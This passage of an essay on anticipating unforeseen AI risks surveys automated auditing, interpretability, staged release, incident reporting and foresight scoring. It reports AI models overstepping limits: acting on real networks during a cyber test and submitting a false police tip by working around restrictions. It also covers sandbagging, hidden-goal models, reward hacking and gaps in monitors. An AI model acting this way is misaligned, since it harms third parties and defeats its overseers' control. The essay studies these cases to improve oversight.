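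The researchers could now measure what they had suspected, but the measurements did not explain it. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.

A realistic test of one thing can also reveal another. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A fully sealed test would have measured the model's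 skill without revealing this behaviour, but it would also have avoided affecting anyone outside the test.

Human testers mostly miss what is rare. If a behaviour occurs in a share r of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At the 5.9 percent rate of the code experiment, ten questions would have a 46 percent chance of revealing the behaviour, and fifty would have a 95 percent chance. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations, a thousand questions would have a one in a thousand chance. Tests that use only short conversations miss more behaviour. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

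### Automated auditing

In automated auditing, one AI model tests another or reads the records of what it did, which allows far more checks than people could do by hand. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses one model to simulate users and tools, and another to score the resulting conversations. Researchers used it to examine 14 models with 111 starting instructions, and found that some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. People wrote the starting instructions, but the auditing model chose how each conversation went, so it could reach situations that the researchers had not described.

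Most large audits search for something already specified. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar severity.

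The first search failed because it left out relevant transcripts, and the omission was not apparent from the search's size. The second covered far more, but it first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so it would have missed anything a model did offline. The reviewer was also a model related to those under review. If both treat some behaviour as normal, the review will not report it, much as two teams with the same training leave the same gaps in their lists.

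Automated monitors work best once somebody knows which behaviour to look for. Anthropic has since built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, which blocks attempts to break out of a test environment and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). It would probably have stopped several of the earlier incidents, but nobody knew to build it before they happened.

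### Reading internal activity

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing, without relying on what it writes. They can investigate whether a model recognises that it is being tested, or plans something that its written reasoning leaves out. Before the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's researchers found strategic thinking in the model that was often unspoken and sometimes in service of unwanted actions, TechRadar reported. The most disturbing examples came from early versions, and the researchers said they had substantially reduced the problems before release. The best time to find such problems is before release, when developers can still change the training.

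Some evidence suggests that access to a model's insides helps investigators find hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data found the goal, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. The experiment was easier than real life because the teams knew they were looking for something and the organisers could tell when a team had found it.

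The main weakness is that people have to label what they see. Researchers can search for activity that resembles deception because they have examples of deception to compare it with, but they have no such examples for behaviour that nobody has named. *An Emergent Mirage* also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, although the persona research found a pattern that could switch the behaviour on and off. Until somebody reconciles these results, a monitor built on one pattern may fail on a model trained slightly differently.

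### Staged release

A company can also release a model to a few users first and learn from what they do with it. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, says that it had models of the Mythos class in February 2026, offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence, and made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Many companies secured their systems in the meantime, so the delay gave others, as well as Anthropic, several months to prepare.

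Staged release is a good way to find questions about how people will use a model, such as what customers will trust it with. But partners chosen for cyberdefence will notice problems with cyberdefence, and are less likely to find out how a lonely teenager uses the model or what happens when a million people use it to apply for the same jobs.

It also assumes that the danger starts at release. The fourth incident in Anthropic's search involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an internal evaluation, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model the company has no plans to release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that, for risks from misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. That seems right, because staff may have been using the model for months by then.

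### Incident reporting

Behaviour that these methods miss may still turn up as an incident. Incident reports reveal questions that arise when a system is used among people and institutions outside the laboratory. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described cases where Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and the company briefed the White House and notified each agency. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it could not complete its task, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

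In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached one that the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip, posing as a possible witness. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions barred it from opening or using accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but left it free to submit forms. Like any list of prohibitions, this one covered only the dangers its writers had thought of. The tip went to spam, and homicide investigators never saw it.

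According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The full delay was 81 days, 72 of them before Anthropic discovered the tip. The other incidents had similar or longer delays. Of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, it dates the earliest to April, and it began its review on 23 July.

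| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth case of access to real systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three cases disclosed in July | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | About three months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

The tip raised at least two questions that somebody has to decide. May an AI system under test submit anything to a public authority? If it does, how soon must its developer tell the authority? If these questions were first clearly stated at the discovery, they came at least 72 days after the decision to run the exercise, so the lead time was negative.

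One could argue for an earlier date. In 2025, O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* discussed tests in which Claude had tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal, and noted that any model able to send a message can take all sorts of unexpected actions. That discussion was about models reporting apparent crimes, and the model in Philadelphia had seen nothing to report. Still, a careful reader could have asked what else a model might send to the police, and thought of forms.

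Reports cover only what somebody notices and chooses to publish. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, and a company that disclosed none might have had fewer incidents or looked less hard. Companies also decide how to classify what they report. Anthropic told Congress that its access incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, and later walked this back. The misconfiguration is an engineering problem, but a model that goes on to attack real systems through the connection also raises a question about training, which people could miss if a log records only the misconfiguration. If companies kept a shared log with consistent categories, researchers could use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next incident is to be of a new type.

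### Early warning signs agreed in advance

Cremer and Whittlestone call early warning signs "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. They choose the signs from experts' maps of which advances lead to others. A sign is useful only if somebody watches for it and people have agreed how to respond when it appears. It can then show that a known question has become urgent, but it cannot reveal a question that nobody put on the map.

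Companies now set such signs for themselves. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's researchers estimated that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

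So nearly four months later, outside experts with unusual access could say only that a warning sign had plausibly appeared. A threshold such as "dramatic acceleration" leaves room for this uncertainty, because somebody has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Warning signs should be specified as carefully as forecasting questions, with a named source, a date for checking and a judge outside the company. When the company revises a threshold, it should also keep the old wording on record, as Anthropic did for automated research in its August report. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the models or the definition changed.

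### When a search finds nothing

Most searches for unknown behaviour find nothing serious, and people then have to decide how much they can conclude from that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. The company still raised its overall rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, from very low to low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes.

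METR examined this part of the report in October. According to thezvi, it questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

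How far such a verdict should reassure anyone depends on how often the review would miss a high risk, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that before the review the chance of a high risk is 20 percent, and that a review of a safe company reports a low risk 95 percent of the time. If the review would also miss a high risk 60 percent of the time, a reassuring report lowers the chance of a high risk to

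0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.14.

If the review would miss a high risk only 10 percent of the time, the same report lowers the chance that the risk is high to about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often such reviews miss things. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that developers' training may have taught models to do well on the alignment tests.

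Researchers can measure how often a method misses some kinds of problem by planting them. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second team tries to find the misbehaviour without being told what it is. The hidden-goal experiment worked this way, and Anthropic's risk report also uses evidence from deliberately bad training. The share of planted problems that the second team finds probably overestimates the share of all problems the method would catch, because the first team can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour it has thought of.

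## Preparing when the question is still unknown

Lists and audits will miss some questions. People can still prepare for them, much as a hospital stores blood without knowing who will need it. Most useful measures either keep a choice open longer or settle in advance who may act when a surprise comes.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a health service is considering an AI system that would decide which patients see a specialist. Its managers know of no serious objection, but they accept that one may turn up and give this a chance of 0.3, which is the catch-all on their list. Committing now pays 100 if there is no sound objection and loses 200 if there is one. The expected value is

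0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

Waiting two years costs 15, because patients go without the benefits in the meantime. If there is a sound objection, it surfaces in that time with probability q, and the managers drop the plan and lose only the 15. If it does not surface, they go ahead and take the loss of 200 as well. The expected value of waiting is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 200 − 15 = 60q − 5.

Waiting is therefore better when q exceeds 0.25. For any chance of an objection p, loss L and cost of waiting c, the condition is

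q > c / (pL).

The gain of 100 does not affect the comparison because the managers can still collect it after waiting. They also need only a rough estimate of how often and how soon similar projects have met an objection, even if they have no idea what the objection might be.

Waiting helps only if somebody is learning in the meantime. Doctors learned from women taking the pill that it could cause blood clots, and the question about death arose only once doctors used ventilators on patients with destroyed brains. If the health service leaves its system unused for two years, q will be close to zero. Running a trial in one hospital during that time is usually better.

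The managers could also commit in a form that they can undo, for instance by keeping enough experienced staff to take the decisions back. Say this costs 10 and reduces the loss from 200 to 50, because they can stop soon after the trouble appears. The expected value is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 45,

and waiting beats this only if q exceeds 0.83. The numbers are invented, but the advantage is general. Reversibility limits the loss even when nobody sees the objection coming.

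People can easily overestimate how reversible a choice is. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it, which is why the American government could order Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get them back. Adopting a system also becomes harder to reverse over time, as the Collingridge dilemma implies, because experienced staff retire and other departments come to rely on it. Managers should switch the system off for one day a year to check that they can still work without it.

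Some choices cannot be made reversible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that whoever first settles another star system may hold it indefinitely, since a star system is probably easier to defend than to attack. They propose an international agreement not to send probes to other star systems for now, so that people can first think about settlement with the help of better AI. The possible loss is enormous and a few years' delay does little harm, so waiting is worthwhile even if q is tiny.

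### A century in a decade

An objection is less likely to surface in time when everything else is changing quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the changes from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

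People would not think ten times faster just because technology advanced ten times faster. If they did, history would run the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its real pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have their own timetables. The American drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of a meeting of its advisers, which may be one reason they met about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results. The Harvard committee on brain death took about seven months from invitation to report, which was fast. At ten times the pace of change, almost six years' worth of new technology would arrive in that time.

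Suppose objections to systems like the health service's take five years on average to surface and are equally likely to appear at any moment. Then q, the probability that an objection has surfaced after t years, is 1 − e^(−t/5), or 0.33 after two years. If technology moves ten times faster, a delay that forgoes 15 in benefit lasts only ten weeks instead of two years.

| Pace of technology | Delay that costs 15 | q | Value of waiting | Value of committing |
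|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 years | 0.33 | 14.8 | 10 |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 0.18 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Ten times as fast | 10 weeks | 0.04 | −2.6 | 10 |

The table seems to favour haste only because it keeps p at 0.3. People who have had less time to look for objections will have missed more of them, so p should be higher. If it is 0.4, committing is worth −20 and waiting ten weeks about −32, so the managers should drop the plan unless they can use the reversible version, which is still worth 30. That figure assumes they can stop the system before the loss exceeds 50, which is harder when the harm builds up faster.

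### Reserves, authority and dates

In 1952, Copenhagen hospitals could ventilate hundreds of polio patients by hand because the city had medical and dental students, who had enrolled for other reasons. A reserve of people doesn't need to be trained for a particular question, as long as they have general skills and somebody can redirect them.

AI companies have a similar reserve in the staff and computers they use to make models more capable. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that companies could move resources from capabilities to safety for a few months during a temporary pause. He said they could also use training methods that are 2 to 10 times slower but better for alignment, which they can hardly do in the middle of a race.

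Reserves look wasteful in years when they aren't needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the preparation for an intelligence explosion would cost little if it proved unnecessary. That is true of training a few specialists, but less true of keeping hospital wards empty in reserve.

A reserve is of little use if nobody has the authority to deploy it. The Harvard committee had prestige but could not change the law, and twelve years passed between its report and the American model law. An authority whose powers cover only a list of named dangers will have trouble with a new one, just as the instructions that barred Claude from opening accounts did not bar it from submitting a false police tip. It is better to define the powers by the size of the effect, such as serious harm to more than a thousand people. Broad powers invite abuse, so each order should expire after a few months unless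 the legislature confirms it.

The body should also exist before an emergency. Irving recalls that other governments listened more readily to evidence from METR and other outside researchers when the institute, itself part of a government, presented it alongside its own evidence.

Review dates make people re-examine a rule even when nobody has complained. Reviews should be frequent enough to happen before a choice becomes hard to undo, and reviewers should ask what they would add if they were writing the rule that day. When change is too fast for scheduled reviews, an event chosen in advance can trigger one. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing on a trigger point beforehand, such as when AI has automated half of the work of machine learning researchers.

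Most triggers, like early warning signs, depend on somebody having already thought of the danger. A trigger for unknown questions has to rely on scale or novelty instead. Regulators could review any AI product that gains 100 million users within a year, whatever it does. A company could stop and investigate when the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that its next incident will be of a new type rises from 15 to 30 percent.

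A voluntary trigger is weak because the people who set it can change it. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. One careless competitor could therefore lead a company to weaken its safeguards, which is a good reason to put triggers into law.

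Lazar favours adaptable procedures, and the American model law of 1980 on death shows how one can work. It counts a person as dead when either the circulation and breathing or the whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning. It leaves doctors to establish this by "accepted medical standards", so they can improve the tests without waiting for a legislature. The law left less room for disagreement about what death is, and most of the later disputes were about that.

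### Repairing a law afterwards

The original list of practices banned by the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, did not include "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of such tools to 2017, so the question was hardly new. Euronews (2026) reports that European rules had treated the images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and that no single law specifically prohibited making them. The episode therefore tests how fast lawmakers can correct an inadequate answer, which is easier than responding to a question that nobody had asked.

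The changes to the Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not mention such a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added one in March 2026. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* traces the ban to an international outcry over Grok, a chatbot on X that had briefly let people generate sexualised pictures of real people. The Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The amendment came into force in July, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026.

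Nine months, from March to December, is quick for a law covering 27 countries. If change were ten times faster than it is now, those nine months would bring as much change as more than seven years do today.

Luck also helped the ban pass quickly, because lawmakers were already amending the Act for other reasons. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that they rushed the ban through the wrong process when they should have used Article 112 of the Act, which requires the Commission to assess the list of banned practices every year. EDRi has a point about procedure, but an annual assessment followed by a separate bill would probably have taken longer.

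EDRi's wider objection is harder to answer, because if a law is easy to amend, lawmakers can easily weaken it as well as repair it. The same amendment postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and EDRi fears that reopening the Act will encourage industry lobbyists to try again.

The repair was also incomplete on its first day, because enforcement lagged behind the change in the law. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible, UA.News reports. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the Act requires, fifteen months after the deadline. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services, and is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated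 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Leaving problems to later AI

If AI speeds everything up, it may also help people answer the questions it raises. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the sceptic's case for leaving those questions to AI. On this view, many of the problems on their list will arise only after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If that AI is badly misaligned, it will take control and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. The sceptic concludes that alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

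They accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today will make little difference once AI can do it much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. When the question is unknown, the sceptic can add that work done now must rely on guesses, whereas AI can work on the question later, once it is known.

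MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems arrive before advanced AI can help solve them. AI may damage public reasoning before anyone can use it to repair the damage. A small group might also seize a country with the help of moderately capable AI, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.

Other opportunities to prepare end before the problem arrives. Countries are now setting precedents on autonomous weapons that may last for decades, just as the Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost sixty years. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in their posts. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent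 chance of having everything, but whichever developed superintelligence first would no longer have a reason to share.

These replies work well for problems people can already name. They give less guidance on unknown questions, because nobody can say whether one will come early or late. Much depends on the kind of question. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models are better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that need intuition, though he does not expect the gap to last for years. Whether a patient with a beating heart is dead has no checkable answer. An AI might set out all the considerations in an afternoon, but doctors, courts and families would still have to accept a conclusion, and acceptance took them much longer than the reasoning did.

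The health service example gives a rough idea of how much AI would need to help. At ten times the ordinary pace, waiting is worthwhile only if AI makes objections surface more than seven times faster than they do now. That may be possible for software faults, which AI can find by running the program, but it is much less likely for objections that patients raise only after living with the system for years.

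A sensible plan is to leave much of the research to later AI and settle now who will make the decisions. The decision-makers must also be able to use that AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2025 many American and British officials in sensitive posts could not easily use the best public models. Changing the rules on confidentiality and purchasing would make such models easier for officials to use, which would help with almost any question.

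### Acting early, staying flexible, waiting or slowing down

People who agree that surprises are coming still recommend different policies.

| Policy | Case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | Rules are easier to make before companies and voters depend on the technology | The rules may answer the wrong question |
| Stay flexible | Works for questions that nobody has thought of | Fails if change outruns the people who must adapt |
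| Wait for evidence | Avoids the cost of rules against harms that never come | The evidence may arrive after the decision is hard to reverse |
| Slow development | Gives more time for every question, including unknown ones | Needs rivals to slow down too, and delays the benefits |

The EU's requirements for high-risk AI illustrate the difficulty of acting early. Lawmakers wrote them in 2024 and postponed them two years later, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

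The effect of waiting for evidence depends on who waits. A hospital that waits does not use the new system, but a government that waits before regulating usually lets companies keep selling it by default. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the government's kind of waiting to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison is fair when the precaution is cheap, as insurance is. It is weaker for a ban or a licensing system, which can cost a great deal if the expected harm never occurs.

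In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues for pausing AI development now because he expects several of the most basic debates among experts about AI to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everybody at about 50 percent, and says this figure is imprecise and reflects those unsettled debates.

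The argument does not depend on putting the risk at 50 percent rather than 5, a choice that a critic could say ignorance does not justify. In the condition q > c / (pL), a loss as large as everyone's death makes waiting worthwhile even if p is small. But the same reasoning would justify waiting on almost any technology, since somebody can imagine a tiny chance that it causes a catastrophe. Irving therefore needs evidence that the risk is well above tiny, and in the interview he points to reward hacking, which persists in released models although their makers have tried hard to stop it.

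Irving wants more time mainly for research on alignment, which he thinks has hardly begun to explore some promising approaches, so the time would be useful even if the debates do not settle. He proposes three levels of government action: defences against biological and cyber attacks, which any country can build alone; pauses of a few months before a company trains a particularly dangerous model; and a treaty for a longer slowdown. He admits that slowing down would mean giving up some benefits, because stronger models do more things better. He thinks the loss would be bearable, because people have barely begun to use existing models, which would keep the economy growing for years.

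Others in the field want something similar. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano would probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough for people to slow down more sharply later. His proposal comes closest to trading progress for reversibility, since it gives up some progress today to keep the ability to stop.

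The main objection to slowing down is that rivals may not do the same. The US Treasury says America cannot pause because China will not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, would be enough for a slowdown, though he accepts that inspections would be imperfect and the burden uneven. He may be right about the number, but those people would be giving up the most, and each would have to trust the others.

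MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to avoid chaotically fast progress, and they suggest, among other things, starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers improve algorithms now, AI will have less room to improve them when it takes over the research, so the fastest period may be less extreme. This would help only if the early progress spreads the change over more years. If it just makes superintelligence arrive sooner, people will have less time for the questions they have not yet thought of.

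A partial slowdown can reduce how much AI must speed up the discovery of objections before waiting makes sense. With technology advancing at ten times the ordinary pace, the health service needed a speedup of more than sevenfold. If a treaty halved the pace of technology, a fourfold speedup would be enough.

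## Scoring a foresight exercise

A group that lists questions and prepares for them should later check whether it listed the right ones. This requires separate scores, because the usual scores for forecasters compare answers with outcomes and leave out questions nobody asked.

### Measures for a list

Suppose that a group wrote down 40 questions about a new technology ten years ago. Ten important questions have come up since then, and six of them were on the list. If K is the number of questions listed, N the number of important questions that came up, and H the number that are both, then

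share caught = H / N = 6 / 10 = 60 percent,

share that proved important = H / K = 6 / 40 = 15 percent.

A group can easily catch a larger share of the important questions by listing more. With 400 questions it might have caught eight of the ten, but only 2 percent of its entries would have proved important. If tracking each question takes two hours a year, the 40-question list takes 80 hours a year, or about 13 for each important question caught. The 400-question list takes 800 hours, or 100 for each. That may still be worthwhile where missing a question would be very damaging, but only lists of similar length can be compared fairly.

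The group should also work out the median lead time. Suppose the six questions were on the list 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 years before somebody had to make a decision that depended on the answers. The median is four years, but this overstates how well the group did, because it leaves out the four questions the group missed. If other people raised those one year before the decision, at the same time as it, and one and two years after it, the median for all ten is only a year and a half. The list may also have added less warning than the lead time suggests. If a newspaper raised the nine-year question six months after the group did, the list added six months of warning.

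Finally, the scorer should check whether anyone acted on the list. For each question caught, the scorer looks for a decision that someone made differently because of the list, such as a new budget or a changed rule. If two of the six questions caught led to such a decision, the list made a difference to two of the ten questions that mattered.

Some of the four missed questions may have been impossible to formulate when the group met. If one of them depended on a later discovery, the group anticipated six of the nine questions it could have, or 67 percent. That figure is fairer for judging the group's search, but 60 percent, the share of all ten questions, is better for judging how well prepared people were.

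One exercise is weak evidence of how good a method is. A method that finds 80 percent of important questions on average would still catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight. It also helps to know what a quick list would have caught. If an exercise caught six questions and two people could have found five of those in an afternoon, the full exercise added one.

AI may offer a way to test foresight methods without waiting ten years for each result. Startups that build AI forecasters test them on snapshots of past data to see how different instructions would have changed the forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Researchers could test list-making the same way, by giving a model only documents from before 2015, asking it for 40 questions, and checking them against the events of the next ten years. The model's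 training data would also have to stop at 2015, or its questions might draw on later events.

### Who should do the scoring

All these figures depend on judging which questions turned out to be important and whether an entry on the list matches one of them. Suppose the list contains "How will AI agents affect the law?" and courts later argue about whether a contract is binding when copies of one agent negotiated it for both sides. The person who wrote the entry may sincerely remember having contracts in mind, especially since hindsight makes people believe they saw things coming, but a stranger would see only a vague question. If generous scoring by the authors raises the number of matches from six to eight, both shares go up by a third.

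The scorers should therefore be people who did not write the list. One of them should choose the important questions before seeing the list, because anyone who has just read 40 questions will think of those more easily. Others can then match the chosen questions to the list.

The group should publish the criteria with the list, as it would for a forecasting question. It might count a question as important if a national legislature, a regulator or a highest court had to decide it. It might count an entry as a match only if a reader at the time could have learned from it what somebody would have to decide. The criteria should also name the scorers and the date of the check. A group that chooses its criteria afterwards will tend to prefer ones that suit its list, perhaps without noticing.

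Some studies of old forecasts have separated the roles in this way. The foundation Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents containing long-range forecasts and hired the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology to extract and assess at least 400 forecasts from them. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists rated the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

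### The 1937 report on new inventions

In July 1937 the National Resources Committee, a U.S. government planning body, released *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a report directed by the sociologist William Ogburn. It was 450,000 words long, and President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*.

*A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article, lists 13 inventions that the committee wanted planning boards to study immediately. Seven clearly became important: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber and television. Newspapers sent by facsimile, petrol made from coal, and farming in trays changed American life very little. Prefabricated houses, car trailers and aircraft that could climb and land steeply fall in between. Counting only the first seven, 54 percent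 of the inventions proved important. This is far above the 15 percent in the hypothetical example, but all 13 inventions already existed in some form, which made them safer choices.

Most impressively, Ogburn also asked what the inventions would do to people. He thought air conditioning might draw factories to warmer regions, and that television could increase the power of propaganda. He asked whether, because of the cotton picker, "the surplus labor of the south" would "flood the northern and western cities", and whether governments would act in time. He feared that the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic. About five million of them left the South between 1940 and 1970, although economic historians disagree about how much of this migration was caused by machines and how much by better wages elsewhere. Machines did not pick half of the American cotton crop until about 1960, more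 than twenty years after his warning.

However, Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace had already raised the question in 1936, two weeks after a public trial of a mechanical cotton picker. He had heard that an efficient picker might displace over half a million tenant families, and Time reported that the question had troubled the cotton-growing South since the trial. The committee therefore gave the question more publicity but added little or no lead time.

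The committee also did not get the permanent board it wanted to keep watch on new inventions. Congress abolished the committee's successor in 1943 and did not set up an office for assessing technology until 1972. People did notice the report, since the Senate's printing committee was soon considering a resolution to print it as a congressional document (Walsh (1937), in *Technological trends and national policy*), but printing its warnings would not have meant acting on them.

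Nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, the jet engine and the electronic computer are not among the 13. At least three of these were foreseeable in 1937. Wells had written about atomic bombs in 1914, Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle had run a jet engine that April. The 13 were a shortlist, though, and the missing inventions could appear elsewhere in the long document.

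The committee's omissions alone can't show what share of the important technologies it anticipated, because that calculation requires an independent list of what mattered. On a list of nuclear weapons, antibiotics, jet travel, computers, television, plastics, air conditioning and the cotton picker, the committee anticipated four out of eight. A different list of eight could give a score of two or seven.

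The committee's own research suggests how long scorers should wait. The committee studied 19 useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, 14 more before commercial success, and another 12 before the invention was in important use. A check after ten years would have been too early for most of them. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* quotes a 1947 passage in which Ogburn still did not know how much newspapers would use facsimile.

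### Clarke's expected and unexpected inventions

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962; reproduced at length in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divides the mistakes of past prophets into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, a person has all the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, argued that powered flight was impractical at about the time the Wright brothers were building their aeroplane. In a failure of imagination, a person does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, and the spectroscope later proved him wrong.

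Both men gave wrong answers to questions they had asked. Even Comte, Clarke's example of failed imagination, had raised the question of what stars are made of.

Clarke's two lists of inventions and discoveries come closer to recording what forecasters missed. Each has 16 entries. The "unexpected" list contains those he believed nobody had foreseen much in advance, including X-rays, photography, transistors and nuclear energy. The "expected" list contains ideas, from submarines to telepathy, that had been around for hundreds or thousands of years, whether or not they were possible.

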